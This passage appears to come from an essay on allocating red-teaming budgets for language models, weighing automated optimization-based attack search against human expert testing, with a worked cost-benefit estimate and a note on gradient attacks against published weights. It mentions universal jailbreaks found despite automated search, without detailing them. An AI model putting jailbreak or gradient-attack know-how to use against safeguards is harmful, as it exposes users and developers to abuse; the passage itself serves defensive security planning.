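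The published figures do not show how the companies divide their money. OpenAI, for example, reports its automated search in processor hours and its outside testing in weeks.

### Why optimization may deserve a larger share

Attackers' abilities change faster than some faults can be fixed, so a red team has a reason not to spend nearly everything on simple tricks, even if most attackers use them. Coding agents have already built better attack algorithms from published ones, and next year a hobbyist with an agent may be able to find a weakness that takes a specialist to find this year. A developer can search for it now, with full access to the weights and gradients that most attackers of a closed model lack.

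The value of finding a fault early can be estimated roughly. Suppose a search costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault that current attackers can't find. Without a fix, there is a 20% chance that they would find it during the model's lifetime and do $10 million of damage. If the fix works, the search saves an expected

0.3 × 0.2 × $10 million = $600,000

or three times its cost. It would break even if the chance that attackers find the fault were only about 7%. The case is weaker if the developer can merely block the particular prompt that the search found, because attackers may then reach the same weakness with another.

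Even with more processor time, an automated search can miss attacks that experts would find. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search. Part of any budget increase should therefore pay for people to decide what to optimize, study why an attack worked and look for related weaknesses.

The best time to search for attacks depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can continue searching after release and update its filters, as OpenAI does. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a gradient attack on them and nobody can recall the copies, so the developer has to search before publishing.
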